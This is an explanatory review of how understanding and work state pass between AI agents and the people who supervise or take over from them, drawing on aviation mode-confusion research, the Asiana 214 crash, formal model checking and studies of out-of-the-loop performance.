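# Keeping people's understanding and the state of the work intact when control passes between AI agents and humans

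## What has to pass from one party to the other at a handoff?

A handoff is the passing of control over unfinished work from one party to another. Hospital staff hand off their patients at the change of shift, pilots take back control from the autopilot, and drivers of partly automated cars take the wheel when the system reaches its limits. With AI agents, handoffs now also happen in ordinary computer work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds that the user supervises the agent only to a limited degree. So when the agent stops and the person has to continue, the person has often not followed the work. They may lack an understanding of what the agent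 was doing, and a reliable record of what it has done, what is still pending and what can be undone.

Researchers in aviation, driving and medicine have studied handoffs for decades, mostly with trained people and with machines that do a fixed set of things. It takes some care to apply their findings to an AI agent that can send an email, edit a spreadsheet and cancel a contract within the same task.

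Most of the vocabulary turns up in a job as small as a house move, which a tenant gives to an agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software, data or equipment for a person | A program that books the van, ends the electricity contract and redirects the post |
| Operator | The person who delegates to, supervises or takes over from an agent | The tenant |
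| Handoff | Any passing of control over unfinished work from one party to another | The tenant gives the agent her list of things to arrange |
| Takeover | A handoff in which the person receives control from the agent | The electricity company will only speak to the account holder, so the tenant rings it herself |
| Handback | A handoff in which the person returns control to the agent | After the call she tells the agent to carry on |
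| Mode | A setting or condition that changes what the same input does, or what the system does by itself | With Caps Lock on, the same key types a capital letter |
| Mental model | A person's working idea of how a system behaves | The tenant expects the agent to ask before it spends money |
| Work state | Everything about an unfinished task that its next holder needs | The van is certain, the electricity contract still runs, and nobody has dealt with the post |

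The terms "takeover" and "handover" are not standard across fields. FAME's *Takeover* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, lists them as synonyms for a transition in either direction. In the narrower usage, a takeover always runs from agent to person, so the term shows which way control passes. Direction matters because a person and an agent who receive the same job lack different things.

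### Knowing the situation and knowing the system

Situation awareness is the usual name for knowing what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises its three levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will probably do next. The tenant reaches the first level when she reads that the electricity contract ends on the 30th. She reaches the second when she connects that date with the fact that she keeps the flat until the 2nd, and the third when she sees that the cleaner, due on the 1st, will have no power for the vacuum cleaner. A screen that shows her only the date helps her perceive the situation, but she has to do the understanding and projecting herself.

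*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists the questions that airline pilots asked about cockpit automation when they described incidents: What is it doing now? What will it do next? Why did it do this? The questions match Endsley's levels fairly well, but "why" goes beyond them, because a pilot can't answer it from the instruments without also knowing how the automation works.

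That knowledge is the mental model. It covers how the system behaves in general, whereas situation awareness covers what is happening now, and a person can have either without the other. The tenant may know that the agent asks before spending money but not know that it has done nothing since noon because a website logged it out. Or she may see the cancellation letter on her screen and take it for a draft because she wrongly believes that the agent never sends anything without her approval. A better status display would help her in the first case but do little in the second. When a system has modes, a person needs to know both which mode it is in now and what it does in that mode. Mistaking the current mode is called mode confusion.

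The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that awareness of an AI system should include its current and projected performance, its status, and the information it has. The committee expected people to find it harder to keep their mental model of the system accurate, because a system that learns changes in what it can do and in how it will act in a given situation. This was an expert judgement, but it is plausible. Unlike pilots, who train for a particular aircraft, most people who use an agent get no training for it, and the model behind it may change from one month to the next.

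### Who starts the handoff, and with how much warning

Two taxonomies from automated driving sort handoffs by who starts them and how soon control must change hands. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* separates scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers, and distinguishes those the system starts from those the driver starts. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* lists imminent, scheduled and user-initiated handovers. Work with software agents involves much the same kinds of handoff, plus one at the beginning, when a person delegates a job the agent has never held.

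In planned delegation, the person has time to prepare the handoff, but the agent still receives a goal with little information about the limits of its authority. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that an agent's authority within a workflow is often much less explicit than the outcome the person asked for. Someone may permit an agent to gather information but still expect to make the consequential decisions themselves. For example, a tenant who tells an agent to "sort out the electricity" has not said whether it may sign a two-year contract.

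When the agent asks for help, the person gets a question and usually some time to answer it, but how much more she needs to know depends on the question. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 12% to request missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. A person can type in a password with almost no understanding of the work, but to choose between approaches she needs to know what the agent has found so far and what each option would rule out later. The percentages describe one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying sessions by hand because of privacy constraints.

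The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, hardly long enough for anyone to lose track of the work. But by early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. A person who comes back after a turn that long may find a lot of work she has never seen.

When a system stops suddenly, the person taking over also gets no warning. In the interviews for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who use semi-autonomous cars, one driver recalled the system turning itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. The study describes a paradox in which the system gives up control when the driver, having relied on it, is least likely to have been following the road. The driver knows too little about the current situation and why the system stopped, and has too little time to work out either.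 An AI agent's user often has more time, because a half-edited document stays as it is. For that user, the time pressure comes from whatever the task involves outside the computer, such as a van reservation that lapses at noon.

A person who interrupts an agent knows why she did it, but she may not know exactly how far the agent had got. Feng and colleagues, who examined 22 agent systems, distinguish interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user directly assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the workflow. In both cases, somebody has to decide whether the agent aborts actions in progress at once or finishes the current step, and how to roll back safely afterwards. Many interruptions never become takeovers. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases,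 and because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive in 17%. Only about 14% of interruptions came from people who had received enough help to go on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

At handback the agent becomes the receiver again, and it doesn't know what the person did in the meantime or why. Even a small gap in what it knows can interrupt the work. In *CrabOS*, a design for an operating system that people and agents share, Yang and Ma (2026) give the example of a user who says "continue editing this page". The user can see which page, but the agent has to identify it from a screenshot or a description. Yang and Ma argue that people face this problem at every handoff because their work state is in windows and selections, while the agent's is in its conversational context and memory.

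### Authority, work state and understanding

In these cases, the receiver lacks at least one of three things: authority (who may act), work state (how things stand), and understanding (why they stand that way and what comes next).

Medical definitions of a handover already make part of this division. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* adopts a definition in which health professionals exchange information about a patient and also transfer control or responsibility. Aslanidis, Chytas and colleagues (2012), in *ICU handover*, define a handover as a transfer of authority and responsibility to a named recipient; their definition omits information. Lee, Phan and colleagues (2016), in *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, treated the handoff of information, responsibility and accountability separately, and found that all three were associated with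 how staff perceived patient safety. They surveyed staff attitudes, so their results cannot show that any of the three prevents harm.

"Information" covers both the state of the work and an understanding of it, though. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) separates the two in a proposed protocol for passing a failing task from an agent to a person. One component transfers the work state, which includes the conversation, the original request, partial results and the state of the task at the moment of failure. The other is a summary meant to help the person understand what the agent was attempting, why the handoff was necessary and which trigger set it off.

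A person can receive control without the understanding needed to use it well. A driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* explained that flinching and grabbing the wheel is enough to take over the car, even unintentionally. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* distinguishes "sufficient" control, where the driver can steer and manage speed, from "full" control, which comes only when situation awareness is complete. Many people who accept a task from a software agent presumably have only sufficient control, able to click and type without knowing what the next click will do. Mirsky and colleagues warn that escalation to a human is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise.

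Understanding can also pass without control. Suppose the tenant has read every message and knows why the end date of the electricity contract matters, but nothing has stopped the agent. She rings the company to move the date, and the agent sends a second cancellation while she is on the phone. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) hold that a check of the receiver's understanding supports a transfer of responsibility but does not authorise it. Somebody has to authorise it separately. Work state can also fail to pass. A tenant who has full control and understands the plan, but cannot tell whether the deposit for the van went through, may well pay it twice.

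Missing understanding is harder to notice, because the record may be complete. Peter Naur described such a case in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group of programmers had written a compiler, and a second group set out to extend it, using the full program text and additional documentation. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. These patches made no use of facilities inherent in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. The second group had the records and, by Naur's account, plenty of motivation, but it lacked what he called the theory of the program, the insight into the design that would have shown where a new part belonged.

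This is one author's account of one project in which both groups were human, but it fits agents rather closely. A person who takes over an agent's half-finished code is in group B's position, usually with less time and sometimes less skill.

Woods and Sarter offer a reason why complete records fail. They distinguish data availability, which means that the data exists somewhere in some form, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to extract meaning from it. A log of four thousand lines can hold every action an agent took and still be close to useless to someone who has five minutes to read it. In their view, a display helps when it lets people notice more than they were specifically looking for. A bare log rarely does that.

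The three current customer-service products that Zhu and colleagues discuss mostly make information available to the person taking over. Microsoft Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative. Intercom Fin can add an AI-generated summary of what it attempted, and Salesforce Agentforce keeps the whole history within the same email thread. Zhu and colleagues found no test in any of these products of whether the human representative had understood the information. For teams that take over responsibility, they propose a readback in which the receivers explain the scope of the work, apply the relevant knowledge and identify open questions. They concede that even a successful readback does not establish comprehensive understanding.

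## How do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

People often lose track of a machine because they are wrong about which mode it is in. The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors for simple devices, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, repeat his recipe for causing such errors, which is to let the way people do something differ between modes.

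*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the "VCR" button and starts a film. Then the phone rings and she presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in VCR mode and mute is a television command. The remote has no display, and its buttons look the same in every mode, so she has to remember which mode she last selected.

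Mistakes of this kind seldom do much harm on a simple device. It does nothing until somebody presses a button, so the person usually sees the result at once and tries again.

### Modes that change by themselves

An airliner's autopilot gives its users more to keep track of. Pilots enter targets such as an altitude or a speed, choose a mode, and then mostly watch, an arrangement called supervisory control. Sarter and Woods (1995) argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the autonomy of such systems has created new kinds of mode problems that the older idea of mode error doesn't cover.

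One reason is that the system's mode can change when nobody has touched anything. A mode change is called uncommanded when no pilot asked for it at that moment. Pilots can change an autopilot's mode with a button, but it can also change because of the situation, such as when the aircraft reaches the altitude the pilot entered, or because of the system's own protective logic. On the Boeing 737-300, if the pilot has asked for too steep a climb, the autopilot switches from the mode that holds the rate of climb to one that keeps the airspeed safe.

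Even a pilot's own input can have an effect he did not intend. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash at Bangalore, where the crew did not realise that the aircraft was in a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, and any altitude limits the crew has programmed have no effect. One of at least three ways to enter the mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was that close, so he had no reason to expect a mode change or to look for one on the display. The crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

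With the remote control, a person who is wrong about the mode has to press something before anything goes wrong, but in a highly automated aircraft, things can go wrong when the person does nothing. Sarter and Woods call this failure to step in an error of omission. The wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time.

The same thing can happen in a car. Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal to let the car slow for the curve. The cruise control took over again just below 40, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which luckily was empty.

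In Andre and Degani's analysis of this incident, even a driver who understands cruise control perfectly cannot tell from the controls what the car will do when he lifts his foot. It will either keep slowing down or return to the set speed, depending on whether he set a speed earlier. The switches are in the same positions in both cases, so he has to remember whether he set one.

Woods and Sarter call it an automation surprise when a crew does not expect what the automation does or fails to do. They found that crews mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. In their view, the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives little feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

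The pilots' questions about their automation, mentioned in the previous section, can all be read as questions about modes. "What is it doing now?" is about the current mode, "Why did it do this?" is about what set off the last change, and "What will it do next?" is about which changes can follow. Sarter and Woods add a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode?

### What twenty pilots knew about their automation

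Sarter and Woods studied 20 airline pilots to find gaps in their mental models of the Boeing 737-300's flight management system. Pilots use this system to program a route that the autopilot then flies, and they make quick changes by entering a heading, speed or altitude on a separate panel. Fourteen of the pilots had airline experience with the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor acting as second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around events meant to expose particular gaps and asked the pilots questions during quiet phases.

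Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern, but they had more trouble with rare events. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Four included this step at once, but one of them thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

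Three of the pilots could describe what the autothrottle does during take-off but had not applied this knowledge to the aborted take-off. Sarter and Woods use the term "inert" for knowledge that people have but do not use.

The pilots also had trouble predicting what the automation would do. Only five could name the two most important mode indications that would appear during the take-off roll. Only five recalled the altitude below which the go-around mode, used to break off a landing and climb away, becomes available. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode and seven knew none, though a pilot might have to leave it in a hurry if another aircraft came too close.

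Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the relevant instrument. The only change on it was that some symbols disappeared.

Five of the six newcomers and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would use it. They were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the automation like a human crew member, who would understand that they wanted to fly to the new altitude.

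The pilots had more problems, and more severe ones, than the researchers had expected from earlier surveys. This suggests that many did not know the limits of their own understanding. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If this is common, asking people whether they understand an automated system is a poor way to find out whether they do.

The study was small, comparing six newcomers with 14 experienced pilots, and all were volunteers. Some of the evidence comes from what the pilots said they would do, and some of those who left out the disconnection later argued that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Because the researchers filled the flight with rare events, the percentages don't show how often pilots are surprised in ordinary service.

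Reports from ordinary service give a better idea of how surprises unfold. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 incidents from 2012 that airline crews reported to a US safety database. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Air traffic controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often ask for changes and the pilots are busy. In 66% of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger, a pilot had made a mistake in operating the automation. In about half of those, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Crews choose whether to file a report, so these figures cannot show how often such events happen either.

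### Comparing the machine with the user's model of it

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what a machine is doing and what its user thinks it is doing, and computer scientists can search for it before it confuses anyone. They describe the machine as a state machine, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. They describe the user's mental model the same way, usually with fewer states. Then they apply the same events to both and compare the resulting states. If some sequence of events leads to states that disagree, the design can surprise a user who has that mental model.

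*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies model checking to an incident from a NASA simulator study. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the altitude capture function that was meant to stop the climb there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off smoothly and, as designed, disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb with no altitude limit. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

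The captain's remark was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. But if he believed that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives, he could only conclude that it had never armed.

That belief is the mental model in Rushby's example. The table shows a slightly reduced version of the autopilot and the pilot's model. It leaves out the altitude-hold button and lets the pilot press the capture button only to arm capture during a climb. A dash marks a case this version doesn't cover.

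| State before the event | Pilot arms the capture | Aircraft nears the target altitude | Pilot selects a climb mode or rate | Aircraft reaches the target altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot: climbing, capture off | climbing, capture on | no change | no change | no change |
| Autopilot: climbing, capture on | – | levelling off | no change | holding altitude |
| Autopilot: levelling off | – | no change | climbing, capture off | holding altitude |
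| Autopilot: holding altitude | – | no change | climbing, capture off | no change |
| Pilot's model: capture off | capture on | no change | no change | no change |
| Pilot's model: capture on | – | no change | no change | capture off |

The two descriptions agree if the pilot's model has the capture on exactly when the aircraft is going to stop at its target. The aircraft is going to stop there when the autopilot is either climbing with the capture on or levelling off.

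The autopilot and the pilot's model of it both start with the altitude capture off, and both change to on when the pilot arms it. As the aircraft nears its target of 5,000 feet, the autopilot starts levelling off. The pilot's model doesn't change, but this does no harm because the aircraft is still set to stop climbing where he expects. If it reaches the target, both end with the capture off. If he selects a climb mode first, the autopilot returns to climbing with the capture off, while his model still has it on. Four autopilot states and two model states make eight possible pairs. Five of these can occur, and the model disagrees with the autopilot only in the pair produced by selecting a climb mode.

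Eight pairs can be checked by hand, but real systems have far more. The technique, called model checking, tries all of them automatically. Rushby's software found the sequence in about a quarter of a second.

Rushby also used the search to test repairs. Two other researchers had gone through the same incident by hand and proposed that the capture should stay armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby added this change to his description and ran the search again. It found a new disagreement, because pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture and the pilot's model did not include this. He corrected that, and the search found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling off, he would think he had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the button ineffective during that phase, and the search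 found no more disagreements.

He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can switch the pilot's model to the wrong state at any moment. This produced many errors. They stopped leading to surprises once he added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action.

Degani and Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* defines the display's role more precisely by sorting events according to what the user can see. An observed event changes both the machine's state and the state of the user's model. When an event is masked, the user sees that something has happened but can't tell which of several events it was. An unobserved event changes the machine's state but not the user's model. The design passes if the user's model always has a next state for whatever the user sees, and if no sequence of events leads to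 a combination of machine state and model state that counts as an error for the task. In Rushby's incident, the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window on the display when the capture disarmed. A careful pilot could have observed this event, but the assumed pilot attached no importance to it.

The search covers every possible sequence of events, which no set of simulator flights can do, but only for the two written descriptions it compares. Rushby didn't know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and he chose the mental model because it was plausible, without examining any pilot's. As he points out, the method doesn't cover operators who can't recall the right model or who have too many other things to attend to. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu likewise describe the proofs as applying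 to a suitably scaled model of the system. If the search finds a disagreement, that is a good reason to look at the design again, but finding none doesn't guarantee that nobody will be surprised.

The method also needs a finite set of states, so only part of it carries over to AI agents. An agent's permission settings are modes, and a designer could list them and check them against what a user would expect. But within each setting, there is no fixed list of what the agent might write or try next.

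### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of mode changes that preceded the accident.

Five nautical miles from the runway, Asiana Flight 214 was well above the normal descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change speed. In this mode the autopilot flies towards the altitude selected on the panel, which was 3,000 feet according to *Asiana 214*, from the aviation news site AINonline. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed, so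 the pilots now had to control it themselves. The pilot flying, the instructor pilot beside him and the observer in the cockpit all failed to notice the change.

The pilot had switched the autothrottle from a state in which it controlled speed to one in which it did not, but his mental model seems to have included only the first. He told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The NTSB's full investigation, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, concludes that a faulty mental model of the automation's logic led him to switch off automatic speed control inadvertently.

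The crew did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling airspeed, and they missed a chance to correct this. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. Switching both off at the same time would have reset the autothrottle so that it could control airspeed again, and Asiana had an informal procedure for doing so. AINonline reports that the two were never off together.

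Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. At 500 feet the levers were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The NTSB says the crew should have broken off the landing because of these two signs. They noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. The NTSB attributes their poor monitoring of the airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Separately from mode confusion, people who mostly monitor become slower to step in.

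The parties disagreed about how much the design was to blame. Asiana conceded that the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed was a likely cause, but argued that the autothrottle should have continued to maintain the proper speed. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The NTSB included the crew's mistakes in its probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which made a mode error more likely and which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

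A pair of state machines would not include the documentation or the training. A broader method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) can take both into account. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis known as STPA to find causes of mode confusion. It treats both people and automation as controllers, each of which acts on a model of the process it controls. An analyst looks for feedback that could leave an operator with an inaccurate model, traces the wrong action that could follow and the loss it could cause, and then writes a requirement to prevent it. The analysis can extend to software, organisations and safety culture. The paper applies the method to the autopilot of the Boeing 777, the type of aircraft that crashed in San Francisco. The method covers more of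 the system than model checking does, but it depends more on the analyst to think of the right scenarios. A worked example also cannot show whether aircraft designed with the method's help confuse fewer pilots.

### Is it only poor training or a poor display?

A sceptic might say that the idea of mode confusion is unnecessary because it only makes familiar problems sound new. On this view, the Asiana pilot had learned too little about the autothrottle and Degani's car lacked an indicator light, and better training and displays would deal with such cases.

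Some evidence suggests that training can help. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, experienced pilots forgot to activate a mode much less often than newcomers did, so practice seems to help. Trippe and Mauro also recommend new kinds of training based on their incident reports.

But experience doesn't seem to close the gaps reliably. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked what had caused them, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. For the simplest event, in which the aircraft overshoots the radio beam it should line up with, 83% of the pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. For an altitude-capture event similar to the one in Rushby's example, 49% did. For an aircraft that failed to meet the altitude limits in its programmed descent, only 21%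 did. Pilots' performance was unrelated to their rank, flying hours, experience with automation or source of training.

This study was a questionnaire that didn't test better training, so it can't rule out that some training would work. Mauro and colleagues think training would work if it taught what each mode controls, which data and targets it uses, and what happens when it reaches those targets. Their results do suggest that the design of the automation strongly influences who gets surprised, since the same group of pilots found some events easy and others very hard.

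According to Boeing research cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a review for an aviation safety magazine, pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode. The review also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused uncommanded changes of the vertical mode. The display announced each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots still deviated significantly from their flight path.

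A sceptic can fairly call the green box a poor display because so many pilots overlook it, but "poor" here means that it leaves people wrong about the mode, so the criticism still relies on the idea of mode confusion. Neither better displays nor more training is enough alone. Training would not have let Degani read the state of his cruise control from its switches, and the word HOLD on a display is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know that nothing is controlling the airspeed in that mode.

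Mode confusion is the mismatch that bad training, bad displays and the machine's own rules produce together, so the objection is right that it is not a separate cause. Woods and Sarter similarly describe a breakdown in coordination between people and automation, rather than blaming either human error or over-automation. Looking at the mismatch is useful because it leads to a particular transition that a designer can change. The first repair Rushby tested, which the two other researchers had proposed, changed when the capture disarms. This removed the captain's surprise without retraining anyone or adding a display.

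How far designers can simplify the modes is still disputed. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, and Rosenkrans reports that Boeing engineers had presented a new design with seven. Mauro and colleagues doubt that the automation can become much simpler, because it has to fly the aircraft through a complex and changing environment with very little help from the pilot.

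## Why is it hard to take over from automation that has been working well?

A person can know which mode a machine is in and still take over badly. The usual explanation still comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). When designers automate most of a job, the person still has to handle the rare, difficult cases but loses the practice and up-to-date knowledge of the work needed to do so.

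### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts from the premise that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator those they could not work out how to automate. The operator is also expected to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

Taking over takes manual skill. An experienced operator in a process plant moves the output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a good operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. He also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

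Knowledge of how the plant works fades as well. People recall what they often use, and in Bainbridge's view they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps his predictions and decisions in his head, rather than the raw readings he based them on, and he needs time to build these up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

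Operators struggle to keep paying attention to automation that is working well. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing was happening. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller may open the inlet further, and the level looks normal until the inlet can't open any more.

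The more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator gets. He therefore has less skill than usual when he takes over, even though something has gone wrong and the job needs more. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

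Bainbridge reviewed other people's studies and ran no experiment herself. She assumes that operators lose both manual skill and track of the current situation, but skill presumably fades over months or years, while an operator can lose track of the situation within a single shift. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test only the second loss. She also allowed for easier cases. A process that is cheap and simple to stop can shut itself down, and one that changes slowly gives the operator several minutes to work out what is happening.

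### What happens in experiments when the automation fails

People are out of the loop when they are slower or worse at taking control because they have only been monitoring the automation, or not paying attention at all. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made route decisions in a simulated driving task, with five levels of help from an expert system. At the lowest level, they had no help. At the next three levels, the system recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest level, it decided alone.

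When the expert system then failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had worked with full automation took longer. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing, since these participants had received decisions instead of working them out. Lost skill is unlikely to explain the result, because the task was new to everyone.

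In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a dynamic control task at various levels of automation, with staged failures. They recovered from the failures less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But their situation awareness was higher, not lower, when the computer chose between the options.

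In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a pattern they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make things worse when it fails. They had tested this earlier in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

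In that analysis, automation counts as higher if it does more of a given stage of the work, or if it extends to a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, with a tie where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

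τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If performance after a failure gets worse with every step up in automation, all pairs are in the opposite order and τ is −1. If there is no relationship, τ is near 0.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
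| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the individual experiments vary a lot. For performance after the failure, τ is −0.84 in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and about zero in the 1999 experiment. Four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two found an improvement. A rank correlation also shows only the direction of a change, so a designer can't learn from the table how much worse people get.

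The loss looked much larger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation, and the average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured this, and two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis had worked on both. The larger loss would make sense if people remember a situation better when they have chosen the actions themselves. The claim that people should keep choosing the actions is therefore plausible, but it rests on very little data.

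The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system. Crews worked without this automation and with three different degrees of it. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did not handle the fault significantly worse, and their situation awareness was better on the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems. They have also questioned whether the ranking method supports the meta-analysis's conclusions.

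Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working, so the system may well have helped the crews deal with the fault. They add that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop when there was more automation.

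Their point about the valve seems right, and it matters for other automation. A person may have to take over because the machine has broken down or made mistakes, or because a working machine has met a problem it can't handle. In the second case the machine can still provide accurate information, and the nuclear study suggests that trained people may lose little or nothing. The study can't show what happens in the first case. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect applies in real workplaces.

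### Three takeover times in a car

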